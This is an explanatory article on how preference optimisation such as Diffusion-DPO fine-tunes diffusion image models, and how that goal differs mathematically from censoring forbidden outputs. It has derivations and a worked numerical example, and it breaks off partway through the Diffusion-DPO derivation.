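# Preference optimisation for diffusion models, and how it differs from censoring their outputs

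## How diffusion models make images and how human choices become a training signal

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Many well-known text-to-image generators work this way, including Stable Diffusion, a family of models from Stability AI that researchers can download and retrain. Developers first train such a model on an enormous collection of captioned pictures, a stage called pre-training. Afterwards, they or others may want to change what it produces.

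Some people want pictures that are sharper, better composed and closer to the prompt. They usually use preference optimisation, which means training the model further ("fine-tuning" it) on human comparisons so that outputs people prefer become more likely. Others want censoring, which aims to remove a whole class of pictures, such as nudity or imitations of one living painter, without changing the permitted ones. Preference optimisation is already in commercial use. Liu, Shao and colleagues report in their 2024 survey, *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, that Stability AI applied one such method, Diffusion-DPO, to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3.

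### Learning to predict noise

Training begins by ruining pictures on purpose. Take an image $x_0$, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and mix it with noise:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a textbook by Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), uses this notation. Here $\epsilon$ is a list of random draws from a bell curve, one for each number in the image, and $t$ measures how far the corruption has gone. The coefficient $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture survives, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much noise is added. At $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$, a viewer could still make out the subject through heavy grain. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which made the approach competitive, used 1,000 noise levels. At the last level, $\alpha_t$ is about 0.006, so almost none of the picture remains.

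The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to work out $\epsilon$. The training program added the noise itself and therefore knows the answer, so nobody has to judge anything by hand. One update goes like this: draw a picture from the collection, draw a noise level at random, draw the noise, mix them, let the network predict, and nudge its weights $\theta$ so as to shrink

$$\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \|^2$$

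The denoising error is the squared difference between the added noise and the model's prediction of it. Diffusion-DPO and related methods build their training losses from this error.

Many clean images could have led to the same noisy image $x_t$, and the best prediction, in the squared-error sense, corresponds to an average over all of them. At high noise this average is a blur, as Lai and colleagues point out. An ordinary diffusion model therefore has to turn static into a finished photograph gradually, over many steps.

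### From noise to a picture

Generation starts from pure noise, $x_T$. The network predicts the noise in it, and subtracting that prediction gives a rough guess at the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

The sampler (the program that runs the steps) moves the current image part of the way towards this guess and adds a little fresh noise to produce $x_{t-1}$, then repeats the process. Early steps settle the layout, and later ones fill in detail. Ho and colleagues needed 1,000 passes through the network for one image. Later samplers need far fewer. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), which describes a larger Stable Diffusion model of that name, used 50 for each of its comparison images.

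Stable Diffusion saves more computation by running the whole process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder network expands into pixels at the end. The mathematics is the same as for diffusion on pixels. For an SDXL image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the latent is a 128 by 128 grid.

A prompt enters through a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers. The denoising network takes these numbers, written $c$, as a further input at every step. Developers usually want images to follow the prompt more closely than this alone achieves, and the standard remedy is classifier-free guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) introduced it with a single network that can work both with a prompt and without one. During training the prompt goes missing at random, typically one time in ten, and an empty token $\varnothing$ takes its place. During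 generation the sampler computes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

With $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, $w = 1$ gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values move the prediction further in the same direction. Podell and colleagues used a guidance scale of 8. Raising $w$ makes images for the same prompt more alike. Because guidance changes the images without changing the model's weights, anyone who compares a fine-tuned model with its original should account for the value of $w$ used with each.

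Some newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3, use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity: the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move towards a clean one. *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the path from noise to image is a straight line, the correct velocity is the image minus the noise, and the squared velocity error replaces the denoising error.

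### Why nobody can look up the probability of an image

A diffusion model does not output the probability of an image, so its weights can't simply be adjusted to raise the probability of preferred images. Language models can be trained this way because they write text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and output a probability for each, and the product of those is the probability of the whole text.

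Its sampler adds fresh noise along the way, so countless different sequences of intermediate images can end in the same finished picture. The probability of that picture is the total over all of them, which Ho and colleagues write as an integral:

$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_T)\, dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

It is easy to compute the probability of any single path, because each step follows a bell curve with a known centre and width. The exact probability of an image is intractable because it requires integrating over every path that could produce the image. A thumbnail of 32 by 32 colour pixels holds 3,072 numbers, so with 1,000 intermediate images the integral runs over about three million dimensions.

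A partial workaround is to use samplers that add no fresh noise after the start, for which a change-of-variables formula gives a probability. Lai and colleagues describe this calculation as computationally intensive and warn that training through the entire chain of steps can make the gradients (the signals that determine which way each weight moves) vanish or explode.

Researchers can easily compute a bound on an image's log-probability. Ho and colleagues start from an upper bound on $-\log p_\theta(x_0)$, the negative logarithm of the probability, and show that it splits into one term per noise level. Apart from constants, each term is a weighted denoising error. So if the network's weighted denoising error on an image falls, the lower bound on that image's log-probability rises. The bound and the true value need not move by the same amount, but Diffusion-DPO depends on using the bound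 in place of the true value.

### What a low denoising error leaves out

A low denoising error means that the model imitates its training collection well. Users want something else, and the difference can be quite silly.

Older Stable Diffusion models tended to cut off subjects' heads. Podell and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt for a propaganda poster of a cat dressed as Napoleon, for which versions 1.5 and 2.1 produced cats with their heads out of the frame. The researchers attribute this to how the training images were prepared. Training software needs images of equal size, so a typical pipeline shrinks each picture until the shorter side fits, then crops at random along the longer side. This cuts some animals' heads out of the picture, and a model lowers its denoising error by reproducing such crops as often as they occur in the training data. *BLENDER* (2026), a paper on generating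 training images for recognition systems, also reports that random or centred crops in the training set led to truncated objects in the output.

Podell and colleagues fixed the fault by giving the network the crop position as an extra input during training and setting it to zero during generation. Somebody first had to notice the defect and guess its cause, whereas a person comparing two pictures of cats can reject the headless one without knowing anything about cropping.

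A model with better likelihood can make worse pictures. Ho and colleagues trained one model on the properly weighted likelihood bound and another on the plain, unweighted denoising error. The first was slightly better as a probability model, needing at most 3.70 bits to encode each number in the test images, against 3.75 for the second. But the second made far better pictures by the usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), scoring 3.17 against 13.51. FID compares the averages and spreads of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images, and lower is better. Ho and colleagues also found that most of the bits encode details too fine for anyone to see, which helps explain the result.

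FID can rank models in the opposite order from people. Podell and colleagues asked users to pick their favourite among images from four systems. SDXL with an extra refinement stage took 48.4% of the votes, plain SDXL 36.9%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 7.9% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 6.7%. Yet on 10,000 captioned photographs from the COCO collection, SDXL had the *worst* FID of the three model generations, and its CLIP score was only slightly better. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images to place pictures and their descriptions close together. The score is reasonable evidence of whether an image contains what the prompt named, but weak evidence of whether people would want to look at it. It remains in use, for example as one of five automatic measures in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), a study of preference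 tuning.

### From a choice to a number

The more direct method is to ask people. A rater sees two images for the same prompt and picks one, which gives a preference pair with a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$.

Raters disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, so turning clicks into a training signal requires some model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every image a hidden score $r$ for its prompt, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between the two scores:

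$$P(\text{winner preferred}) = \text{sigmoid}(r_w - r_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

If the gap between two images' scores is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.368, and 1 divided by 1.368 is about 0.73, so people should pick the higher-scoring image in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. The chance is 50% with no gap and about 88% with a gap of 2. We can also use the formula to work out the gap from people's choices. If 73% of raters choose the left-hand image, its score is about 1 higher than the other image's.

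Training fits the scores by minimising $-\log \text{sigmoid}(r_w - r_l)$ over all recorded pairs. For each pair, the gradient with respect to the gap $r_w - r_l$ has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice. This is 0.27 for a pair that already has a gap of 1 in the right direction, and 0.73 for a pair with the same gap in the wrong direction. Choices with low predicted probability therefore have the most influence on the scores. This helps when the scores are wrong but does harm when the rater clicked the wrong button, because the loss treats the two cases identically.

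The scores can come from a separate network called a reward model or, in direct preference optimisation (DPO), from comparing the image model with a frozen copy of itself.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of one image being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, and a comparison between two dreadful images can look exactly like one between two superb images, so a win gives no information about whether the winner is acceptable. The model also assumes that all images for a prompt can be placed on a single scale. If three raters rank images A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and fitting the model to these preferences gives all three images the same score.

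### Keeping the change small

Fine-tuning that only maximises a score can move a model far from its pre-trained version. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over samples from the new distribution, of the logarithm of (new probability ÷ old probability). If the original model answers a prompt with photographs half the time and paintings half the time, and the fine-tuned model gives photographs 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37, counting only that distinction. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Many methods multiply the divergence by a coefficient, beta, and subtract the result from the score they maximise. A larger beta keeps the fine-tuned model closer to the original.

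For a diffusion model, calculating the exact divergence between two sets of finished images requires the same intractable integral as before, so researchers compare the two models' denoising paths instead. Each step of a path follows a bell curve. When the two models' curves have the same width, the divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. That distance depends only on how much the models' noise predictions differ.

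Retraining every weight also takes a lot of compute and memory, since SDXL's denoising network alone has 2.6 billion of them. Many researchers instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights. For each weight matrix it adapts, LoRA trains only two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA adapter has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Switching the adapter off restores the original model.

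## Two goals: favouring better images and excluding forbidden ones

Preference optimisation and censoring both change how often a model produces each image. For a single prompt, let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, produces image $x$. Nobody can compute this probability for a real image, but we can still use it to define the two goals. Both goals amount to multiplying $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ by some factor and then rescaling the results to sum to one. An image that the reference model could never produce therefore stays impossible under both.

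### The best trade between reward and change

Suppose every image has a reward $r(x)$, for instance a Bradley–Terry score fitted to people's choices. A model that only maximised the average reward would produce the top-scoring image every time. The usual objective, which Liu and colleagues set out in their survey, subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model. For a candidate distribution $q$ it is

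$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over images drawn from $q$. The best $q$ has an exact formula:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the total of $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ over all images. The proof is short, and Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives it in a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives $\log p_{\text{ref}} = \log p^* - r/\beta + \log Z$. Put this into the definition of the KL divergence:

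$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \log Z$$

Now multiply by beta and subtract from the average reward. The two reward terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term is the same for every $q$. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p^*$. So $p^*$ is the only optimum.

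The argument needs $Z$ to be finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that it always is when the reward has an upper limit. The formula is much older than image generators. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the formula as an update of beliefs, with $p_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

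The formula is easiest to use as a statement about odds, because $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

One extra point of reward multiplies an image's probability relative to another's by about 2.7 when beta is 1, and by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1. Only differences in reward matter, which is convenient because people's comparisons can show only differences.

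Diffusion models add two complications. First, training usually penalises the divergence between whole denoising paths, which *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes is only an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images. A model can therefore be penalised for changes to the path that don't show in the picture. Second, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that the path version still has $p^*$ as its optimum, provided that training can also adjust the distribution of the starting noise. The ideal sampler would favour starting noise that leads to better pictures, but an ordinary sampler always draws from the same fixed bell curve. *Efficient Controllable Diffusion via Optimal Classifier Guidance* (2025) names two remedies within this kind of training: optimising the starting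 distribution too, or using a special "memoryless" noise schedule. A real training run may therefore miss $p^*$ even with a perfect reward.

### The censored distribution

Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, start from a model that makes both good and bad pictures and want only to stop the bad ones. They call an image malign if it contains an unwanted feature and benign otherwise. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that image $x$ is benign. Their target is

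$$p_{\text{censor}}(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, b(x)$$

where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling". The original notation has $p_{\text{data}}$ for the pre-trained model's distribution and $r(x)$ for the chance of being benign, which invites confusion, since that $r$ is a probability and the $r$ in the KL objective is a score.

The two targets have the same form. If the reward is $r(x) = \beta \log b(x)$, then $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is exactly $b(x)$, and $p^*$ becomes $p_{\text{censor}}$. The reward is 0 for an image that is certainly benign, and it falls without limit as the chance of being benign approaches zero. The censored distribution also follows from Bayes' rule, as the distribution of the model's images given that the image is benign. Lu derives the same result for any label, so restricting a model to benign images is mathematically the same kind of operation as restricting it to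 pictures of cats.

Conversely, any preference target whose reward has a maximum can be written as a censored distribution. Subtracting the highest reward from every reward leaves none above zero, so $e^{r/\beta}$ then lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of keeping an image drawn from the reference model. This censoring is unusual in that it discards ordinary images more often than excellent ones. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis on fine-tuning, derives the KL objective in a similar way, by requiring all rewards to be negative and conditioning on an event called optimality.

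The two goals must therefore differ in how the reward varies across images. For censoring, the reward is the same for all permitted images and drops steeply at the boundary with forbidden ones, whereas for preference optimisation it varies almost everywhere, including among permitted images.

A hard ban is the case in which $b(x)$ is always 1 or 0. If $A$ is the set of permitted images and $p_{\text{ref}}(A)$ their total probability, each permitted image gets $p_{\text{ref}}(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(A)$ and every other image gets nothing. Plenty of other distributions would obey the ban too. A model that draws the same harmless teapot for ever obeys it perfectly. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, raise this problem for text and show what is special about the rescaled original. Call it $p_{\text{ban}}$. For any $q$ that gives forbidden outputs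 no probability,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{ban}}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(A)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ is $p_{\text{ban}}$. For images as well as text, the censored distribution is therefore the closest one to the original, in KL, that gives the forbidden set no probability. It also leaves the odds between any two permitted images unchanged.

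A model that never produces forbidden images must have a KL divergence from the reference model of at least $-\log p_{\text{ref}}(A)$, where $A$ is the set of allowed images. This minimum depends only on how much of the reference model's output the ban removes, so it is small for rare faults but can be large for common ones. One of the models that Yoon and colleagues worked with had learned to draw tench, a fish, from photographs of anglers, and 68.6% of its pictures showed a human face. Banning faces from that model's output requires a divergence of at least 1.16 nats.

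In practice, a classifier has to estimate $b(x)$. Yoon and colleagues define the function as lying strictly between 0 and 1, so their target never reaches zero for any image the original model can make. A classifier may give an ambiguous medical drawing $b = 0.5$, which halves the drawing's weight relative to a plainly benign picture, so a soft ban does rank permitted images by how obviously permitted they are.

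### A model that makes four images

Suppose a model can produce only four images for some prompt: an excellent one, an ordinary one, a flawed one and a forbidden one. Raters who look only at quality give them rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1. The forbidden image gets the same reward as the ordinary one because it is about as well made. With beta at 1, the four weights are $0.10 \times e^2 = 0.739$, $0.60 \times e = 1.631$, $0.20$ and $0.10 \times e = 0.272$. Dividing each by their total, 2.842, gives the third row of the table.

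| Distribution | Excellent | Ordinary | Flawed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Hard ban | 0.111 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Rewards 2, 1, 0, 1; beta 1 | 0.260 | 0.574 | 0.070 | 0.096 |
| Rewards 2, 1, 0, −3.7; beta 1 | 0.287 | 0.634 | 0.078 | 0.001 |
| Rewards 2, 1, 0, 1; beta 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | about 0 | 0.00005 |

The ban moves the model by a KL divergence of 0.105, which is $-\log 0.9$. Preference optimisation with beta at 1 moves it further, by 0.145, but barely changes the forbidden image's probability, which falls from 10% to 9.6% only because the excellent image takes a larger share. The forbidden image stays exactly one sixth as likely as the ordinary one, since the two have the same reward. If raters had found the forbidden image as attractive as the excellent one, its probability would have risen to 22%.

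The forbidden image's reward must be about −3.7 for its probability to fall to 0.1%. The reward must drop by another 2.3 points for each further tenfold reduction, so a probability of one in a million requires a reward of roughly −10.6.

Lowering beta to 0.1 instead, while keeping the original rewards, makes the forbidden image very rare, at about 0.005% of the output. But the excellent image then makes up 99.97% of the output, so a user who asks for ten pictures will almost always get the same one ten times. Lu warns of this collapse for strong rewards in general, and it also happens outside toy examples. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, an existing method called RAM reaches high rewards but produces less varied samples.

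### Whether a ban is only an extreme preference

The argument that these are two goals and not one has three premises:

1. A ban ranks nothing among the permitted images.
2. A finite reward never brings an image's probability to exactly zero.
3. People who say which of two images is better have not said which images are acceptable.

If all three hold, then training on comparisons alone does not give a ban, and a ban alone does not give better pictures.

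A hard ban, by definition, doesn't change the relative likelihood of the permitted images. In the table, the ordinary image is six times as likely as the excellent one both before and after the ban. So if people compared permitted images from the original model with images from a perfectly censored one, the votes should split evenly. Yoon and colleagues accordingly judge their method by precision, the share of outputs that are benign, and recall, by which they mean variety. Neither measures whether people like the images, and they remark that censoring "does not aim to improve" the good ones. Soft bans can change the ranking, as with the medical drawing, but this is a side effect of the classifier's uncertainty.

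The claim about exact zeros is true, and I think less hangs on it than the literature suggests.

An exponential is always positive, so no finite reward removes an image completely. Similarly, Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a language model, with DPO or any other method, can make a text rarer but never eliminate it. The same is true of a diffusion model that draws each denoising step from a bell curve, because a bell curve never reaches zero. But a probability of one in a trillion would satisfy almost any censor, so the practical question is whether people's comparisons could ever produce a reward that low.

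The comparisons would have to contain very few errors. With rewards of −3.7 for the forbidden image and 1 for the ordinary one, the gap is 4.7, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters choose the ordinary image about 99 times in 100. If raters press the wrong button once in 100 comparisons, the forbidden image wins that often by accident, and more data from the same raters would not show a much larger gap. Reducing the forbidden image's probability to one in a million requires a gap of 11.6, so it could win only about one comparison in 100,000.

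The premise about what raters say needs the most qualification, because some raters do have to consider harm. *ImageReward* (2023) describes a dataset for which annotators ranked several images per prompt from best to worst. Under their instructions, harmlessness usually outweighs a close match to the prompt, but an image that matches clearly better and is only slightly harmful can still rank higher, so long as it stays out of "sensitive areas". When two images match the prompt equally well and are harmful in different ways, the annotator ranks the more harmful one lower. Training on that pair then favours the less harmful image, whereas a ban would reject both. The same annotators also ticked boxes for toxic, pornographic and violent content, which provides the yes-or-no labels that a ban needs and a ranking leaves out.

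*Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) used GPT-4 Vision, an AI model that can read images, to score pictures on prompt-following, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, and then averaged the four scores. With this method, a picture that scores 1 for harmlessness and 5 for everything else averages 4, which beats a picture that scores 5 for harmlessness and 3, 4 and 3 for the rest, averaging 3.75. Comparisons can therefore carry information about harm if harm is scored, but high scores on the other criteria can outweigh it.

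One could object that a ban on nudity looks like an ordinary preference made very strong, since whoever imposes it presumably prefers pictures without nudity. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, takes roughly this view. It calls safety "a subset of alignment" and lets a single reward stand for human preference or for safety. The algebra supports this view, since $\beta \log b(x)$ is a valid reward and a hard ban is its limit.

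The objection is right about the algebra, but the two goals have different requirements. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on explaining what vision networks respond to, proves two results that make this difference precise. If *every* image must lie in a permitted set, the closest distribution to the original is the rescaled one, $p_{\text{ban}}$. If only the *average* score must reach some level, the closest distribution is the original multiplied by an exponential of the score, which is the form of $p^*$. In the four-image example, the original model has an average reward of 0.90, and the row with beta at 1 is the closest distribution to it with an average of 1.19.

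A model optimised for a high average score may go on producing forbidden images as long as enough excellent ones offset them. The same can happen within a single image when its reward is a sum of scores. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) rewards an image with a non-toxicity score plus a weighted score for matching the prompt, so depending on the weight, a better match can offset greater toxicity. Someone who wants a ban would reject that trade-off however well the image matches the prompt.

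"Extreme preference" is therefore a fair description of the reward that a ban would need and a poor guide to obtaining one. Collecting more comparisons about quality won't produce it, and lowering beta exaggerates every taste along with the distaste for forbidden images. A cleaner way to pursue both goals is to keep two separate factors:

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\, b(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

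The order of the two steps makes no difference. With a hard ban, the original rewards and beta at 1, the four images get probabilities of 0.288, 0.635, 0.078 and 0. Researchers can also use preference optimisation for removal. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) does this by treating an unsafe picture as the rejected image and a cleaned-up version of it as the preferred one.

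### Malformed hands, stray lettering and horror scenes

People don't label their complaints about images as preferences or bans. One way to sort these complaints is to ask what the model should produce when every available image has the fault. Under a ban it should produce nothing, since the censored distribution does not exist if $p_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is zero. The preference optimum still exists in that case and favours the least bad image.

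By this test, malformed hands are mostly a matter of preference. Somebody who needs an illustration of a pianist would rather have slightly odd fingers than no picture. The fault is also common. The annotators for *ImageReward* marked body problems, which include malformed hands, in 21.14% of images. A developer can still ban a defect of quality, as Yoon and colleagues did with "broken" pictures of bedrooms. But banning malformed hands also raises the share of pictures that hide the hands. Suppose 80% of pianist pictures show the hands, and half of those show malformed ones. Removing the malformed hands leaves 40 good pictures for every 20 with hidden hands, so the share without visible hands rises from 20% to 33%. The ban has worked as defined, but the user may be no happier. Raters who compare pictures can instead favour those that show correct hands.

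Unrequested text is harder to classify as either a flaw or a reason to exclude an image. Given the prompt "A photo of a human", Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced prominent text in 23.7% of images, some of which had only text and no human. Yoon and colleagues treated all of these images as malign and cut the share to 1.24%. A small caption in the corner seems like a flaw that a good portrait could outweigh, but a page of gibberish with no human in it fails the request entirely and is better banned. The prompt also matters, because the same text is correct when the user has asked for a shop sign. The probability that an image is benign must then depend on the prompt $c$ as well as the image $x$, written $b(x, c)$. Rewards for text-to-image models usually depend on the prompt already.

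Both goals are harder to meet when one user wants content that another finds offensive. The *ImageReward* instructions count images that cause psychological discomfort as harmful. But the paper traces much of the toxic and violent content in its images to the prompts themselves. Its example is a request for a realistic horror scene with a monster peering out of a cave, and a user who writes that prompt wants an image that causes some discomfort.

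With pairwise comparisons, the result in such cases depends on how many raters choose each image. If raters split evenly between the monster and a tamer picture, the fitted gap is zero and training does not change their relative odds. If 70% choose the monster, the gap is 0.85, and with beta at 1 training multiplies the odds of the monster over the tamer picture by 2.3, however strongly the other 30% object. A ban would exclude the monster despite that majority, but somebody must first decide that the objection counts. A provider could make $b$ depend on the user, so that an adult who likes horror gets the monster and a primary school does not. The KL argument then gives the smallest change that enforces each rule, but it does not help choose the rules.

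## Direct preference optimisation for diffusion models, step by step

The formula for $p^*$ gives the best model for a given reward, but people who compare pictures supply choices, not rewards. The older solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the image model to raise its score. Lai and colleagues list the drawbacks: the second stage needs fresh samples at every update, developers have to train and run several large networks, and flaws in the reward model can let the score rise without the pictures improving. In 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for language models, which replaces both stages with one loss on preference pairs. Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models later that year as Diffusion-DPO.

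The derivation begins with exact algebra. It then swaps the quantities that nobody can compute for bounds and, at one point, for an approximation.

### Reading the reward off the model

Take logarithms of the formula for $p^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

An image's reward is beta times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after optimisation to its probability before, plus a constant. In the previous section's four-image example, with beta at 1, optimisation raised the excellent image's probability from 0.100 to 0.260 and lowered the ordinary image's from 0.600 to 0.574. The logarithms of those two ratios are 0.956 and −0.044. They differ by 1.00, as do the two images' rewards of 2 and 1.

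The same formula works for a model that is still being trained. Any model $p_\theta$ that makes only images the reference model could also make is the optimum for *some* reward, and substituting $p_\theta$ for $p^*$ in the formula gives that reward, which Lai and colleagues call the implicit reward. Training can therefore adjust the image model directly until its implicit reward fits people's choices.

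When the implicit reward goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, $\beta \log Z$ appears once for the winner and once for the loser, and cancels. For one pair, this leaves the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_l)}\right)$$

The method depends on this cancellation, because computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible image. The two images must share a prompt, since each prompt has its own $Z$. The derivation so far is exact, provided that the Bradley–Terry model describes how people choose.

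### From images to denoising paths

Language models can use this loss unchanged, but diffusion models can't because nobody can compute $p_\theta(x_w)$ or any of the other three probabilities. Wallace and colleagues therefore compare whole denoising paths, written $x_{0:T}$, which consist of the starting noise, every intermediate image and the finished picture.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model now applies to paths too. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* that this replaces the original divergence with an upper bound on it. Training on paths therefore maximises a lower bound on the original objective.

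In return, the ratio between the two models becomes easy to write down. A path's probability is a product with one factor per step, and both models draw their starting noise from the same bell curve, so that factor drops out. With the prompt left out of the notation,

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}$$

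A preference dataset, however, holds only finished pictures. Another model may have made them, and nobody kept the intermediate images. So the reward of a picture becomes an average over all the paths by which the trained model could have arrived at it. Let $\Delta_t$ be the winner's log-ratio at step $t$ minus the loser's. The loss is then

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\right]\right)$$

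where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the unseen paths. This is still out of reach. A sampler runs from noise to whatever picture it happens to reach, and there is no cheap way to draw only those runs that end in a given one. The right paths also depend on the weights, so they shift with every update. And each path needs hundreds or thousands of evaluations, for both models and both pictures.

### One step in place of a thousand

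A sum of $T$ terms is $T$ times their average, so a single step, chosen at random, estimates the whole sum as $T\Delta_t$. The difficulty is the curve around it. The function $-\log \text{sigmoid}$ is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, and for convex functions Jensen's inequality holds:

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}(\mathbb{E}[u]) \le \mathbb{E}[-\log \text{sigmoid}(u)]$$

Suppose half the steps give $u = 3$ and the other half give $u = -1$. The average of $u$ is 1, for which the loss is 0.313, while the average of the separate losses is 0.681. Diffusion-DPO minimises the average of the separate losses, which is an upper bound on the loss at the average $u$. The two are equal only if every step gives the same $u$. A low bound requires the trained model to favour the winner at nearly every noise level, not just on average. Researchers developing later methods have questioned whether a judgement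 about a finished picture should apply to all steps alike.

The loss now needs only a noise level $t$ and a partly denoised image $x_t$. Strictly, $x_t$ should come from the trained model's own denoising path to the finished picture. Liu and colleagues explain that Wallace and colleagues instead added noise to the finished picture, exactly as in pre-training.

This is an approximation, not a bound, so the result can be above or below the true value. It is reasonable at the start of fine-tuning because pre-training taught the model to reverse this same noising process, and for a well-trained model the two sets of paths should be similar. This justification presumably weakens as fine-tuning moves the model away from its pre-trained state. But the approximation takes much less computation, since one line of arithmetic replaces a search through denoising paths.

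### From bell curves to denoising errors

What remains is the log-ratio for one step. Both models' steps follow bell curves of the same width $s_t$, with centres $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the squared distance from its centre, so

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} = \frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2 s_t^2}$$

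Here $x_{t-1}$, a slightly cleaner version of $x_t$, is also random, drawn around the centre $\mu_q$ of the correct denoising step. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the average over $x_{t-1}$. The random scatter adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it cancels and leaves $\mu_q in place of $x_{t-1}$. This average can stay inside the log-sigmoid because Jensen's inequality doesn't have to be applied to every average at once, so the step is exact given the noised pictures.

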